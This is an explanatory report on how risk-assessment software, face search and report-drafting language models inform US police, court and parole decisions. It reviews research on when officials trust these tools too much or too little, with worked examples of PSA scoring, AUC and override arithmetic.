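# Handing Criminal Justice Decisions to AI: Evidence on Trusting It Too Much and Too Little

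## How software came to advise police, judges and parole boards

In the United States, police officers, prosecutors, judges, prison staff and parole boards make decisions about the same person one after another, and software now contributes to most of these decisions. Some programs estimate how likely someone is to miss court or commit another crime. Others match faces and fingerprints, and since about 2023 some have drafted police reports and summarized case files.

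The law nearly always leaves the decision with a person, who may rely on the software too much or too little. Over-reliance means following a tool's output when the available evidence shows it is wrong. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring an output that would have led to a better decision. Delegation means passing part or all of a decision from a person to a tool, whether by law, policy or habit.

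The US Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024), a survey for the president, uses "AI" broadly enough to include ordinary regression models, and reports that such conventional statistics make up most of what agencies use.

### One case, from suspicion to parole

Suppose someone breaks into a hardware store at night and a camera catches his face. Software may already have influenced where police were patrolling, because some commanders assign patrols using programs such as PredPol and HunchLab, which forecast where crime is likely. Brookings' *Understanding risk assessment instruments in criminal justice* describes both, along with Patternizr, a New York Police Department program that points detectives to crimes similar to the one they are investigating.

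To decide whom to suspect, the detective can run the camera image through a face search, which compares it with a database of photographs and returns the closest matches. Suppose one of them is a 21-year-old man, and officers arrest him after further investigation. At the station, a machine scans his ten fingers and looks for his record. According to the US Department of Justice, often no human examiner takes part in this comparison unless prosecutors want the prints as evidence. But a trained examiner usually reviews partial prints from a crime scene. The arresting officer then writes a report or edits a first draft, which some police departments have begun to produce from body-camera audio, according to the Council on Criminal Justice, a US policy organization.

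A prosecutor decides whether to charge the suspect and with what. According to Brookings, district attorneys in Chicago and New York have used predictive models to focus on high-risk people, while San Francisco's has used an algorithm that hides information about race from whoever decides the charges.

Soon afterwards a judge decides, with the help of a risk score, whether he goes home before trial and on what conditions. The score is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to miss court, be arrested again or commit violence. If the court convicts him, a judge chooses the sentence, often with another risk score in the file. Prison staff then choose his facility and housing unit. They need to know how he will behave inside, but most of the tools they use for this predict crime after release. Risk scores also inform the parole board's decision on whether to release him early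 and the parole officer's decision on how closely to watch him.

### Inside a risk score

The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, is the easiest of these tools to examine because every number in it is public. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy, created it in 2013. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which helps courts use the PSA, says its developers started with 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions. Only about half were usable. The others had incomplete data or involved people who had stayed in jail, and nobody can observe whether a jailed person would have missed a hearing if released. This selective labels problem, in which outcomes exist only for people whom judges released, complicates every attempt to measure how accurate such a tool is.

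The PSA turns nine factors into three results: a score for failure to appear in court, a score for new arrest, and a flag for new violent arrest. Say the man in the example has one old misdemeanor conviction, a charge pending from the spring, and one missed hearing last year. With the point values in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), his assessment looks like this.

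| Factor | His answer | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 21 | – | 2 | – |
| Current violent offense | No | – | – | 0 |
| Pending charge | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prior felony conviction | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prior violent conviction | No | – | 0 | 0 |
| Missed hearing, past two years | One | 2 | 1 | – |
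| Missed hearing, earlier | No | 0 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | No | – | 0 | – |
| **Points** | | **4** | **7** | **2** |
| **Result** | | **4 out of 6** | **5 out of 6** | **No flag** |

(A dash means that the factor is not used. For the first and third results, a conviction of either kind adds a single point. Four or more points trigger the violence flag.) A clerk could calculate the scores by hand, but Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (2022) strictly prohibits this on the ground that people make mistakes.

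The points come from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how strongly each factor is associated with an outcome, taking the other factors into account. A Stanford Law School fact sheet (2019) quotes the researcher Christopher Lowenkamp as saying that the weights started as odds ratios, which the developers simplified to make scoring easier. The final model does not include jobs, housing, mental health or drug use. Surprisingly, a pending charge, which no court has yet tested, adds three points to the new-arrest score, while a prior felony conviction adds one, though a felony often brings a sentence to incarceration, which adds two more.

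A risk score becomes a recommendation, meaning an explicit proposed decision, only when a fixed rule converts it into one. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* tells each jurisdiction to draw up its own grid for this, with the failure-to-appear score down one side and the new-arrest score across the top. Judges, prosecutors, defense attorneys and jail staff decide together what goes in each box. The grid doesn't include detention because it is meant only for people the judge has already decided to release.

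In the grid of Tuolumne County (2024), a rural part of California, scores of 4 and 5 put the man on Release Level 3 of 4, which means court reminders, a monthly check of his criminal record and a monthly check-in. If he had missed two hearings instead of one, his scores would be 5 and 5. He would stay on Level 3 in Tuolumne, but the grid in the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* would put him on its highest level. The statistics are the same in both places, and the difference comes from local policy.

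Local rules can also bypass the scores. Someone with no criminal record who is charged with first-degree violence may score very low, so many places make exceptions for serious charges. Arizona Courts go straight to "maximum conditions" for a list of offenses that includes armed robbery, and for anyone with a violence flag.

### COMPAS, face search and language models

Most deployed tools, like the PSA, are simple statistical formulas. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, found only one working system built on modern machine learning. That system, at Pennsylvania's parole board, is a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. The count is probably a little low, since the Justice Department cites PATTERN, the federal prison system's tool, as an example of boosted regression.

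COMPAS, the best-known commercial product, is also essentially a weighted sum, but it is larger than the PSA and more of it is secret. Northpointe (now Equivant) first developed it in 1998. It uses 137 variables from a questionnaire that combines official records with the person's own answers, including how hard it is for him to find a job above minimum wage. The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), Northpointe's manual for staff, lists the inputs to the violence score (age, age at first arrest, history of violence, education and work, past noncompliance) but withholds their weights.

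Age strongly affects the score. The manual describes a 51-year-old man with several arrests for assault and other violence who was first arrested at 33. He scores 3 out of 10. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, he would score 8.

Those numbers are ranks. A 4 means that about 30% of a comparison group looks less risky and 60% looks more risky. The agency chooses the comparison group and can also move the cut-offs. The usual cut-off for "high" is 8, but Northpointe's *COMPAS Risk & Need Assessment System* (2012) suggests that a rural community might prefer 7 and a city 9, so a person who scores 8 could be rated high risk in the rural community but not in the city.

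Outsiders can't check how COMPAS calculates its scores, whereas the PSA's formula is public. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to reconstruct part of the COMPAS calculation from records in Broward County, Florida. The maker's documentation describes a straight-line relationship with age, but they found that the raw general score seemed to fall by 0.056 per year of age up to about 33 and by only 0.021 per year after 50. They lacked much of the questionnaire data, so this finding rests on assumptions they could not verify. They also cite documented cases in which people received wrong COMPAS scores because of errors in their criminal history data and had no way to correct the score after the decision.

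Face search software learns from a large number of photographs how to turn a face into a string of numbers, rather than using a list of factors that someone wrote down. It then ranks the faces in a database by how close their numbers are to those of the face in the search image. Unless someone sets a minimum similarity, it will return a nearest match even if the right person isn't in the database.

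Language models, the AI systems that produce text, are even less like a points table. A risk score is a prediction that can be checked against whether the person later comes to court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi studied risk tools partly because the correctness of a legal opinion is much harder to measure. A police report drafted by a language model is also hard to check, because one false sentence among forty true ones does not show up in any statistic.

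### How to tell whether a score is right

For tools that do predict something, a few terms recur throughout the research. Imagine 100 people whom a judge has released. A tool has labeled 30 of them high risk and 70 low risk, and after a year the records show this:

| | New arrest | No new arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Low risk | 8 | 62 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

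The base rate, the share of the whole group with a new arrest, is 20%. The 18 people in the high-risk row with no new arrest are false positives, and the 8 in the low-risk row with a new arrest are false negatives. The tool got 74 people right, but a tool that called everybody low risk would have got 80 right, which is why researchers put little weight on plain accuracy. Moving the line between high and low risk reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat where to draw it as a value judgment that data cannot settle.

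The usual summary measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which does not require choosing a cutoff. It is the chance that the tool scores a randomly chosen person who reoffends above a randomly chosen person who does not. In this example, 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs can be made of one person with a new arrest and one without. The person with the new arrest has the higher label in 744 pairs and the lower label in 144, and the labels tie in 712. Counting each tie as half gives 1,100 out of 1,600, or 0.69. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect tool would give 1.

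When an outcome is rare, a larger share of the people a tool flags are false positives. Suppose the tool predicted violence, with a base rate of 5%, and made errors at the same rates as before. Out of 100 people, it would correctly flag 3 of the 5 who were violent and wrongly flag about 21 of the other 95. About seven in eight flagged people would be false positives, even though the AUC would be no worse than before.

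Calibration is a separate matter, namely whether the predicted probabilities match what happens. The same score can correspond to different arrest rates in different places. In Tuolumne's grid, 47% of people with a new-arrest score of 6 avoid a new arrest. The county borrowed that figure from the places where researchers developed and validated the PSA. Boone County Adult Court Services' *Boone County, Missouri Release Conditions Matrix (RCM)* gives 70% for the same score. A Boone County judge who used the borrowed figure would expect 53 of every 100 such people to be arrested again, while the county's own figure implies 30. The tool may still rank people equally well in both counties, since the share who avoid a new arrest falls with each higher score in both tables. The gap could come from differences in policing, waits for trial, or whom judges release.

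### Four degrees of delegation

How much of a decision has passed to a tool depends on what the official receives from it and what the official must do to decide differently.

| Degree | What the official receives | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A score or a list, with no proposal | PSA scores alone; COMPAS charts in a sentencing file; face-search results |
| Recommendation | A proposed decision that the official is free to ignore | A PSA grid in front of a judge |
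| Default | An answer that stands unless someone gives a reason | COMPAS risk levels in a probation office |
| Decision without review | A result that takes effect with nobody checking it | Routine ten-finger print matching |

*An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice*, a RAND report (Warren, Ballard and Anderson, 2026), cites another scale with five levels of autonomy, from a tool that the user directs at all times to a system that runs with no human intervention. This scale suits AI agents better than courtrooms. The PSA and COMPAS would both be at or near the bottom, even though a score that a judge may glance at is very different to work with from one that an officer must justify rejecting.

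COMPAS is an example of the second situation. Its manual encourages officers who disagree with the computed risk level to make an override, meaning a human decision that departs from the tool's score or recommendation. The officer records a reason, and supervisors monitor it. Northpointe, the tool's maker, expected overrides in about 10% of cases in one document and in 8% to 15% in another, so it expected staff to agree with the computer about nine times in ten. That may be right if the scores are good, but it is a lot of agreement to expect with a tool whose official role is "decision support".

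The PSA grid can drift in the same direction. Its guide describes it as a help to judges, but also calls the levels "presumptive" and advises jurisdictions to limit the situations that justify exceptions, because otherwise "exceptions may overshadow the rule". In Tuolumne, pretrial staff may raise a person by one level if the offense is serious, whatever the score, but none of the listed exceptions lowers a level. Brookings would go further and require a detailed explanation from any judge who departs from a recommendation, to keep human discretion while discouraging its arbitrary use. That argument has some merit, but the requirement would also turn a recommendation into a default.

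Police reports drafted by software are hard to classify. Formally, the officer is the author and the draft is raw material. But any text the officer doesn't change goes into the file, so in practice the draft is a default, and its influence on the final report is weak only if the officer reads it closely.

### A century of aids

Statistical prediction in criminal justice began before computers. In 1928 the Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons. He took 21 facts about each man, gave a point for each one in his favor, and showed that men with more points broke parole less often. Illinois began giving its parole board such predictions in the 1930s, though the board still made the decisions. The Stanford fact sheet on the PSA still lists the "Burgess Method" as one way to set a tool's weights.

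Psychologists were running similar comparisons. In 1943 Theodore Sarbin tested college counselors against a two-variable equation in predicting the grades of 162 freshmen. The equation did slightly better, although the counselors had interviews and many more test scores. Paul Meehl collected such studies in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* and found that the formula nearly always matched or beat the expert. This finding became the standard argument for giving officials a formula.

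Corrections agencies adopted risk assessment instruments in stages, and CSG Justice Center (2020) sorts the instruments into generations. Tools such as the Salient Factor Score replaced subjective impressions with a numerical score based on a fixed list of risk factors. The next generation, which includes the Level of Service Inventory–Revised of the 1990s, added factors that can change, such as attitudes and drug use, so that a score could fall as well as rise. Northpointe presented COMPAS as a fourth generation, tied into an agency's case-management software. Some early instruments counted race as a factor, which modern ones do not, and the long-term trend has been toward fewer and more objective items.

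Pretrial courts began using such tools later. Virginia had its own instrument in the 2000s, and Kentucky adopted the PSA in 2013. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Implementing the PSA* lists Arizona and New Jersey from 2017, Utah from 2018, and many counties, ranging from Los Angeles, with ten million people, to Harding County, New Mexico, with 657. More were still joining in 2026. An undated count, *Where Are PRAI Being Used*, found one of the common national pretrial tools in 11 entire states and 178 counties elsewhere. Face search reached criminal justice agencies in the 2000s and spread in the 2010s.

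At each step, the people promoting the tool promised that a human would make the final decision. The Arnold Foundation's leaflet *The Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* says that "the final decision will always be made by a judge". Northpointe left the final decision on risk levels to the criminal justice professional, and Wisconsin's Supreme Court relied on a similar distinction when it allowed COMPAS at sentencing in *State v. Loomis* (2016). The promise has mostly held as a matter of legal authority, but it doesn't cover the work done before the final decision. Burgess's parole boards had a table to compare with their own reading of the file, whereas a judge in a PSA county can receive a file in which software has already weighed the facts and a committee's grid has been used to propose conditions. No legislature or court ever had to approve that whole change at once.

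The newest tools also help police write up the facts of a case. By March 2026, according to the Council on Criminal Justice's *National Task Force Releases New Framework* (2026), agencies were already using automated report-writing programs alongside face recognition and violence prediction. Prosecutors read police reports before charging, and judges often read them before deciding on release, so a language model's wording can now reach officials who never used the program.

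## Theories of why people trust machines too much or too little

An official who receives a risk score, a face match or a drafted report has to judge both how good the tool is in general and whether to follow it in this case. In everyday speech, people use "trust" for both. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a widely cited review, distinguishes them by treating trust as an attitude and reliance as a behavior. Trust influences reliance, but an operator may not use a tool he trusts if he lacks the time or finds that it isn't worth the effort.

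Either judgment can go wrong without the other, as four imaginary judges show.

| | Relies on the tool well in this case | Relies on it badly in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Judges its ability correctly | Knows the score is often wrong, checks the file, and rejects a score that includes another man's conviction | Knows the score is often wrong, but has forty cases that morning and follows it without opening the file |
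| Misjudges its ability | Thinks the score is almost infallible, and follows it in a case where it happens to be right | Thinks the score is worthless, and ignores a correct warning |

Lee and See report an experiment in which people with a strong general tendency to trust automation, as measured by a questionnaire, were surprisingly better at catching its failures. They caught 53.4% of them, while people with a weak tendency caught only 18.7%. Asking officials how much they trust a tool may therefore be a poor way to find out how they use it.

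Sometimes people have good reason not to follow a machine's advice even when they trust it. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff see a risk score while deciding whether to investigate a call. A worker can believe the score and still depart from it because of other information, such as the caller's account or a recent investigation.

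*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of measurement methods, adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. Measuring it requires knowing what the person would have decided alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when someone starts with the right answer and switches to the tool's wrong one. If the person and the tool agreed from the start, researchers can't infer anything about reliance. This makes reliance hard to study in courts, because a judge who agrees with the tool nine times in ten might have agreed just as often without seeing it.

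### Misuse, disuse and abuse

Much of the vocabulary for trusting machines too much or too little comes from aviation and industry. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for relying on automation too much and "disuse" for neglecting it. Lee and See give examples of both. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew didn't step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers offered.

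Parasuraman and Riley used "abuse" to describe designers and managers automating a task without considering how it will affect the people who work with the machine. The operator is then left with whatever work the machine doesn't do. Abuse can lead to misuse or disuse. For example, a county that bought a risk tool to clear a backlog and then gave its officers two minutes per file would make misuse more likely.

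Disuse commonly starts with false alarms, which often occur because designers ignored the base rate when setting the alarm's sensitivity. In the earlier example of a violence flag with a base rate of 5%, about seven in eight flagged people are false positives. An officer who noticed this might start ignoring the flags. He would then lose useful information, because flagged people are still more than four times as likely to be violent as unflagged people (about 3 in 24 against 2 in 76).

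Lee and See's remedy for both problems is trust that matches the tool's ability. They call this match calibration, and the term describes the user's trust, not the risk score. Trust also needs to vary with the tool's ability from case to case. A detective who correctly believes that face search is fairly good overall might still give a match from a blurry night-time frame as much weight as one from a passport photo. In Lee and See's terms, his trust has poor resolution, because it hardly changes when the tool's ability changes a lot. Trust should also be specific to each of the tool's functions and be updated over time. A judge might have good reason to rely on the PSA's failure-to-appear score but not on its violence flag, or to rely on the score less after policing in her county changes.

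People base their trust in a tool on how it has performed, how it works, and what its makers intended. Courts are badly placed to supply this information. A judge sees only part of a tool's performance, because no one can observe what detained defendants would have done if released (the selective labels problem). She also can't look up the weights COMPAS uses. A judge who sees a risk tool as part of a campaign to empty the jail may distrust it even if it predicts well.

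### Why people stop checking

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explain over-reliance mainly through attention. People become complacent about automation when they have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output too much weight and to search less for contrary evidence. It depends on similar lapses in attention.

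Automation bias can produce errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. For example, a judge might skip the page of a police report that describes threats because the software showed no violence flag. Automation bias can also produce errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong output despite evidence against it. A detective might arrest the man at the top of a face-search list even though the man is visibly older than the burglar.

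Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as beginners and in teams as well as individuals, and they concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it. If they are right, a warning printed above a risk score will do little to prevent the bias, and so will a law that merely requires a human to review the score.

A recent experiment seems to contradict them. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then gave them advice, which was sometimes wrong, and they could change their answer. The public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials. The cadets did so less often, which Kahn and colleagues tentatively credit to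 military education and experience with AI.

A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at the task, and people who can do a task themselves have less need of advice, good or bad. In practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, which is close to guessing. The two groups also took the survey at different times, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025.

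Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. If the same holds in courts, officials will check a more reliable risk tool less carefully and be more likely to miss the errors it does make.

### Why people reject a tool that beats them

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the best-known experiments on under-reliance. In the first of its five studies, 361 people played admissions officers and predicted how well real MBA students had done, using test scores, work experience and other application data. Before the main task, some participants watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts, some made 15 of their own, some did both, and some did neither. Each then chose whether the model's estimates or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

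The model outperformed the people in all five studies. But participants who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it, and in most of the studies this was true even of those who had seen it outperform the human. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among people who had seen the model's. Seeing their own larger mistakes did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves. Participants who were equally confident in both mostly chose the human, another case in which people's reliance did not match their beliefs.

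The MBA model was not very good. It earned an average of $1.78 out of a possible $10, compared with $1.38 for the participants, so it missed its target more than 80% of the time. People who saw it miss about twelve times out of fifteen had reason to be disappointed, though abandoning it was still a mistake. But people showed similar aversion when they ranked US states by airline traffic, where the model made only about half as much error as they did.

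The bet was also all or nothing, whereas a judge can follow a risk score in one case and ignore it in the next. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up by the same researchers, found that people were considerably more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Judges will therefore probably resist an advisory tool less than a binding one.

Aversion also depends on the decision. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) describes a meta-analysis of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants, which found that people tended to prefer AI only when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from consumer research and found a small average aversion of about a fifth of a standard deviation. They argue that it varies with context and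 is changing quickly. Judges may respond differently from consumers, but sentencing is much more personal than matching a set of ten fingerprints at booking, so resistance to AI should be stronger in sentencing.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also expect the type of task to affect whether people trust machines too much or too little. Most studies of automation bias have used diagnostic tasks, in which a right answer already exists and a person could in principle find it. Studies of aversion have mostly used predictions of what people will do, which no forecaster can always get right. On this view, officials would be more likely to over-rely on face matches and under-rely on risk scores.

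### The arithmetic of overrides

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a tool can outperform judges on its own and still fail to improve their decisions when they use it as advice. Whether the advice helps depends on which outputs the judges reject.

Suppose every case has a yes-or-no answer. Let N be the number of overrides, and let q be the share of them in which the tool was wrong. Each override of a wrong output adds one correct decision, and each override of a right output removes one. The number of correct decisions therefore changes by

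Nq − N(1 − q) = N(2q − 1).

Now take 1,000 cases in which the tool is right 700 times.

| Overrides | q | Tool's errors fixed | Right outputs spoiled | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0 | 700 |
| 300, at random | 0.30 | 90 | 210 | 580 |
| 300, slightly selective | 0.45 | 135 | 165 | 670 |
| 300, more selective | 0.60 | 180 | 120 | 760 |

Overrides help only if the tool was wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. The judge for whom that share is 45% (q = 0.45) spots errors much better than chance, but she still does worse than if she had followed the tool every time.

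In Allegheny County, a technical fault caused the hotline's tool to display some wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. This is encouraging evidence that people can notice a machine's mistakes, but it does not establish that more than half of the workers' overrides were right.

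All three judges who override in the table do so in 30% of cases, so an override rate alone cannot tell a court whether its judges are improving on the tool. Even the best of them accepts 120 wrong outputs and rejects 120 right ones. She may be over-relying and under-relying equally often while her decisions improve overall. (An accepted error counts as over-reliance only if the available evidence exposed it.)

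*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the loss from following a tool too often or too rarely from the loss caused by failing to tell its good advice from its bad. The judge who overrides at random cannot tell good advice from bad, so she would do best to always follow the tool. She makes 120 fewer correct decisions than she would by following it, all because she overrides too often.

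A more accurate tool is harder for judges to improve on by overriding it. If the tool were right in 900 of 1,000 cases, only 10% of random overrides would correct an error (q = 0.1). To break even, a judge would need a q of 0.5, which means picking out errors five times as well as chance. Courts can rarely calculate q in full because of selective labels. They can't observe, for example, whether a detained defendant would have reoffended if released.

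### When one error is worse than the other

So far every mistake has counted equally, but jailing someone who would have stayed out of trouble is a different kind of harm from releasing someone who commits a crime. Let a false negative cost 1 and a false positive cost L, and let p be the person's risk. Releasing him has an expected cost of p, and detaining him has an expected cost of (1 − p)L. Detention makes sense only if (1 − p)L is smaller than p, which means that

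p > L/(1 + L).

The threshold is 50% if the errors are equally bad (L = 1), 80% if wrongful detention is four times as bad, and 20% if wrongful detention is a quarter as bad. The formula leaves out the cost of jailing people who are correctly detained, and including it would raise the threshold.

A score of 6 for new arrests on the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) corresponds to a 53% risk by the figure Tuolumne County borrowed, but 30% by Boone County's own figure. If the harm to be avoided is a new arrest, a judge who considers wrongful detention and wrongful release equally bad would detain at 53% and release at 30%. A judge who considers wrongful detention four times as bad (L = 4) would release at either figure.

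Choosing L, like choosing a cutoff for high risk, is a value judgment. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe stricter judges as prioritizing the avoidance of false negatives, and more lenient judges the avoidance of false positives. Judges may also care about retribution or deterrence, which a risk score doesn't measure. Two judges can therefore agree about the tool and the person's risk but decide differently. A researcher who counted every departure from a recommendation as algorithm aversion would treat some disagreements about values as mistakes.

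Whether an override is worthwhile also depends on how much worse one kind of error is than the other. If wrongly detaining someone is four times as bad as wrongly releasing someone (L = 4), releasing people whom the tool would detain is worthwhile if the tool is wrong about more than 20% of them, but detaining people whom it would release is worthwhile only if it is wrong about more than 80% of them.

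### How authority drifts to a tool

Workload is the mechanism with the clearest basis in research on attention. An official with more files has less time to look for reasons to disagree. If workload matters, officials should agree with the tool more often on busy days, both when it is right and when it is wrong.

Defaults can make agreeing with a machine easier than overruling it. At the Allegheny County hotline, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to turn away a case that scores 18 or higher out of 20 for the risk that the child will be removed from home. If this requirement itself influences decisions, the share of cases investigated should jump between scores of 17 and 18, where the paperwork changes a lot but the risk changes only a little. People may also forget that they have a choice. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) lists failing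 to recognize that both an automated and a manual option are available as one cause of error. A new probation officer who has never seen a colleague change a computed risk level may not think to change one.

Recommendations can also shift blame away from judges, an effect the economist Alex Albright has looked for in bail records. A judge who follows a recommendation to release someone can point to it if that person commits a crime, but a judge who releases someone against a recommendation has no such defense. Judges seldom face blame for detaining someone unnecessarily, because the mistake stays invisible. Recommendations to release should therefore change judges' behavior more than recommendations to detain. But De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which accountability reduced automation bias, and suggest that this is important for elected judges. The effect of accountability depends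 largely on whether voters punish judges for carelessly agreeing with recommendations or only for mistakes they make on their own.

Lost skill would take longer to appear. An officer who mostly confirms computed risk levels gets little practice at assessing people. After some years, staff who have always had the tool should do worse without it than older colleagues. Their overrides should also become less accurate, so q would fall even if the override rate stayed the same.

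### How a useful tool gets shut out

Rejecting a machine's correct output can do as much harm as following an incorrect one. In 1988 the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) summarizes research finding that people often expect algorithms to be nearly perfect and quickly lose trust in them after even a minor error. In court, this is made worse because judges see mainly one kind of error. If a person with a low risk score commits a crime after release, the judge may well hear of it, but she cannot observe that a person in jail would have been harmless if released. If visible errors lead judges to reject an algorithm's advice, one notorious crime by someone with a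 low score should lead them to detain more low-scoring people in unrelated cases.

Professional identity may also contribute to aversion to algorithms. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* cites findings that aversion is often stronger among experts in the field. Comparing separate studies, Dietvorst and colleagues noticed that people seemed more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves. But experts may also override more because they know more. If experienced judges override more often than novices and the tool was wrong in a larger share of their overrides, they are probably using expertise. If that share is no larger than among novices, pride becomes a more plausible explanation. Professionals also do not always resist automation. Lee and See cite a study in which pilots, who were used to automation, relied on it more than students did.

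Distrust that comes from outdated experience is easy to mistake for pride. Trust depends on a person's history with a tool and on what colleagues say about it, so an investigator who saw face search fail repeatedly ten years ago may still avoid a much better version. Outdated experience can also cause over-reliance, if a once-accurate risk tool gets worse as policing or the local population changes. If outdated experience explains veterans' resistance to an upgraded tool, newcomers should start using it sooner than veterans, and showing veterans recent results should narrow the gap. If the gap doesn't narrow, outdated experience is probably not the main reason for their resistance.

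## How accurate risk tools are, alone and compared with people

Whether an official trusts a risk score too much or too little depends on how accurate the score is. Researchers can check a score's accuracy by comparing it with what released people later did. It is harder to find out whether a judge would have predicted better without the score.

### Validation studies

*Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that AUCs in that review ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) found 36 studies of sentencing tools, covering almost 600,000 people. In the 16 studies that had more than 500 participants and no tool developer among the authors,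 AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.75.

These ranges are similar, but Desmarais and colleagues call the predictive validity of the tools they studied "good to excellent", while Fazel and colleagues call the evidence for theirs "poor to moderate". This is partly because researchers don't agree on what counts as a good AUC. Fazel and colleagues chose not to use fixed thresholds because the published ones are inconsistent.

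Fazel and colleagues also found that AUCs tended to be higher in small studies and in studies that a tool's developers had co-written. Only developers had validated Ohio's system and Britain's OASys, and COMPAS had one large independent study. They rated 14 of the 16 large independent studies as having a high risk of bias, though they concede that their checklist comes from medicine and may be too strict for research on crime. They mention a newer tool, OxRec, as better, with an AUC of 0.76. But Fazel led the study that produced this figure, so by the review's own reasoning it needs independent confirmation.

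A longer questionnaire doesn't seem to improve accuracy much. In *Response to the National Institute of Justice's Request for Input*, Bliss, Butler and colleagues (2024) put both the nine-factor PSA and the much longer COMPAS at 0.65 to 0.70. They expect "at best a modest improvement" from more complex methods such as neural networks.

### What the figure means for one defendant

When a risk tool with an AUC of about two-thirds scores one person who will reoffend and one who won't, it ranks them in the wrong order about a third of the time. A judge assessing one person needs to know how much his score should change her estimate of his risk, which the AUC doesn't show.

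*A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* (2020) reports on released defendants in Kentucky, where the PSA's AUC was about 0.64. About 15% of them missed court. Among those with a failure-to-appear score of 5 out of 6, about 25% did, so even near the top of the scale about three in four came to court.

According to the same analysis, releasing everyone would be 85% accurate, which "vastly" outperforms the PSA. That comparison is unfair, since a rule that treats everyone alike can't help a court decide who needs a reminder or a monthly check-in. But the comparison is a good reason not to jail someone on a PSA score alone.

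In the analysis, 97% of flags for violent crime are false alarms. Desmarais and two co-authors, who defend pretrial tools, reply that the tools predict new violent crime much better than chance. Both claims can be true, since the violence flag in the earlier example was informative even though most of the people it flagged were harmless.

Bliss and colleagues advise judges to treat a score as the average risk of people with similar records, and then consider what the prosecution and defense say about this defendant. That average varies by place, as in Tuolumne and Boone counties. Bliss and colleagues report that a released person with a PSA score of 6 is twice as likely to be arrested again in San Francisco as in Kentucky or Kansas.

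A calibration check would reveal such differences, but only two of Fazel's 36 studies reported one. Both concerned the Static-99, a tool for predicting sexual offenses, and in one, it predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were. The AUC can't detect this problem. A tool that gave every future offender a 30% risk and everyone else 20% would have a perfect AUC of 1, although all its probabilities would be wrong.

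One likely reason for the gap is that many tools produce points or ranks rather than predicted probabilities that can be compared with outcomes. Funding may be another reason. Fazel and colleagues say most of it comes from government agencies, many of which hire a tool's developers to evaluate it.

### Arrests as a substitute for crime

Most of these studies count a new arrest or conviction as reoffending, but many crimes never lead to an arrest, and some people who are arrested are innocent. Ten of the 16 large independent studies in Fazel's review also had gaps in their records, a common problem in American research because researchers usually see only one state's records. Someone who moved to another state and committed a burglary there would be counted as not reoffending.

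Policing also affects risk scores. Suppose two neighborhoods have the same amount of drug use, but police patrol one twice as heavily. Its residents will have more arrests, and a tool trained on arrests will rate them as riskier. *Forks Over Knives* (2020) describes how this can become a loop, in which software sends more police to an area, they make more arrests there, and those arrests enter the data used for the next risk scores, even if crime hasn't changed.

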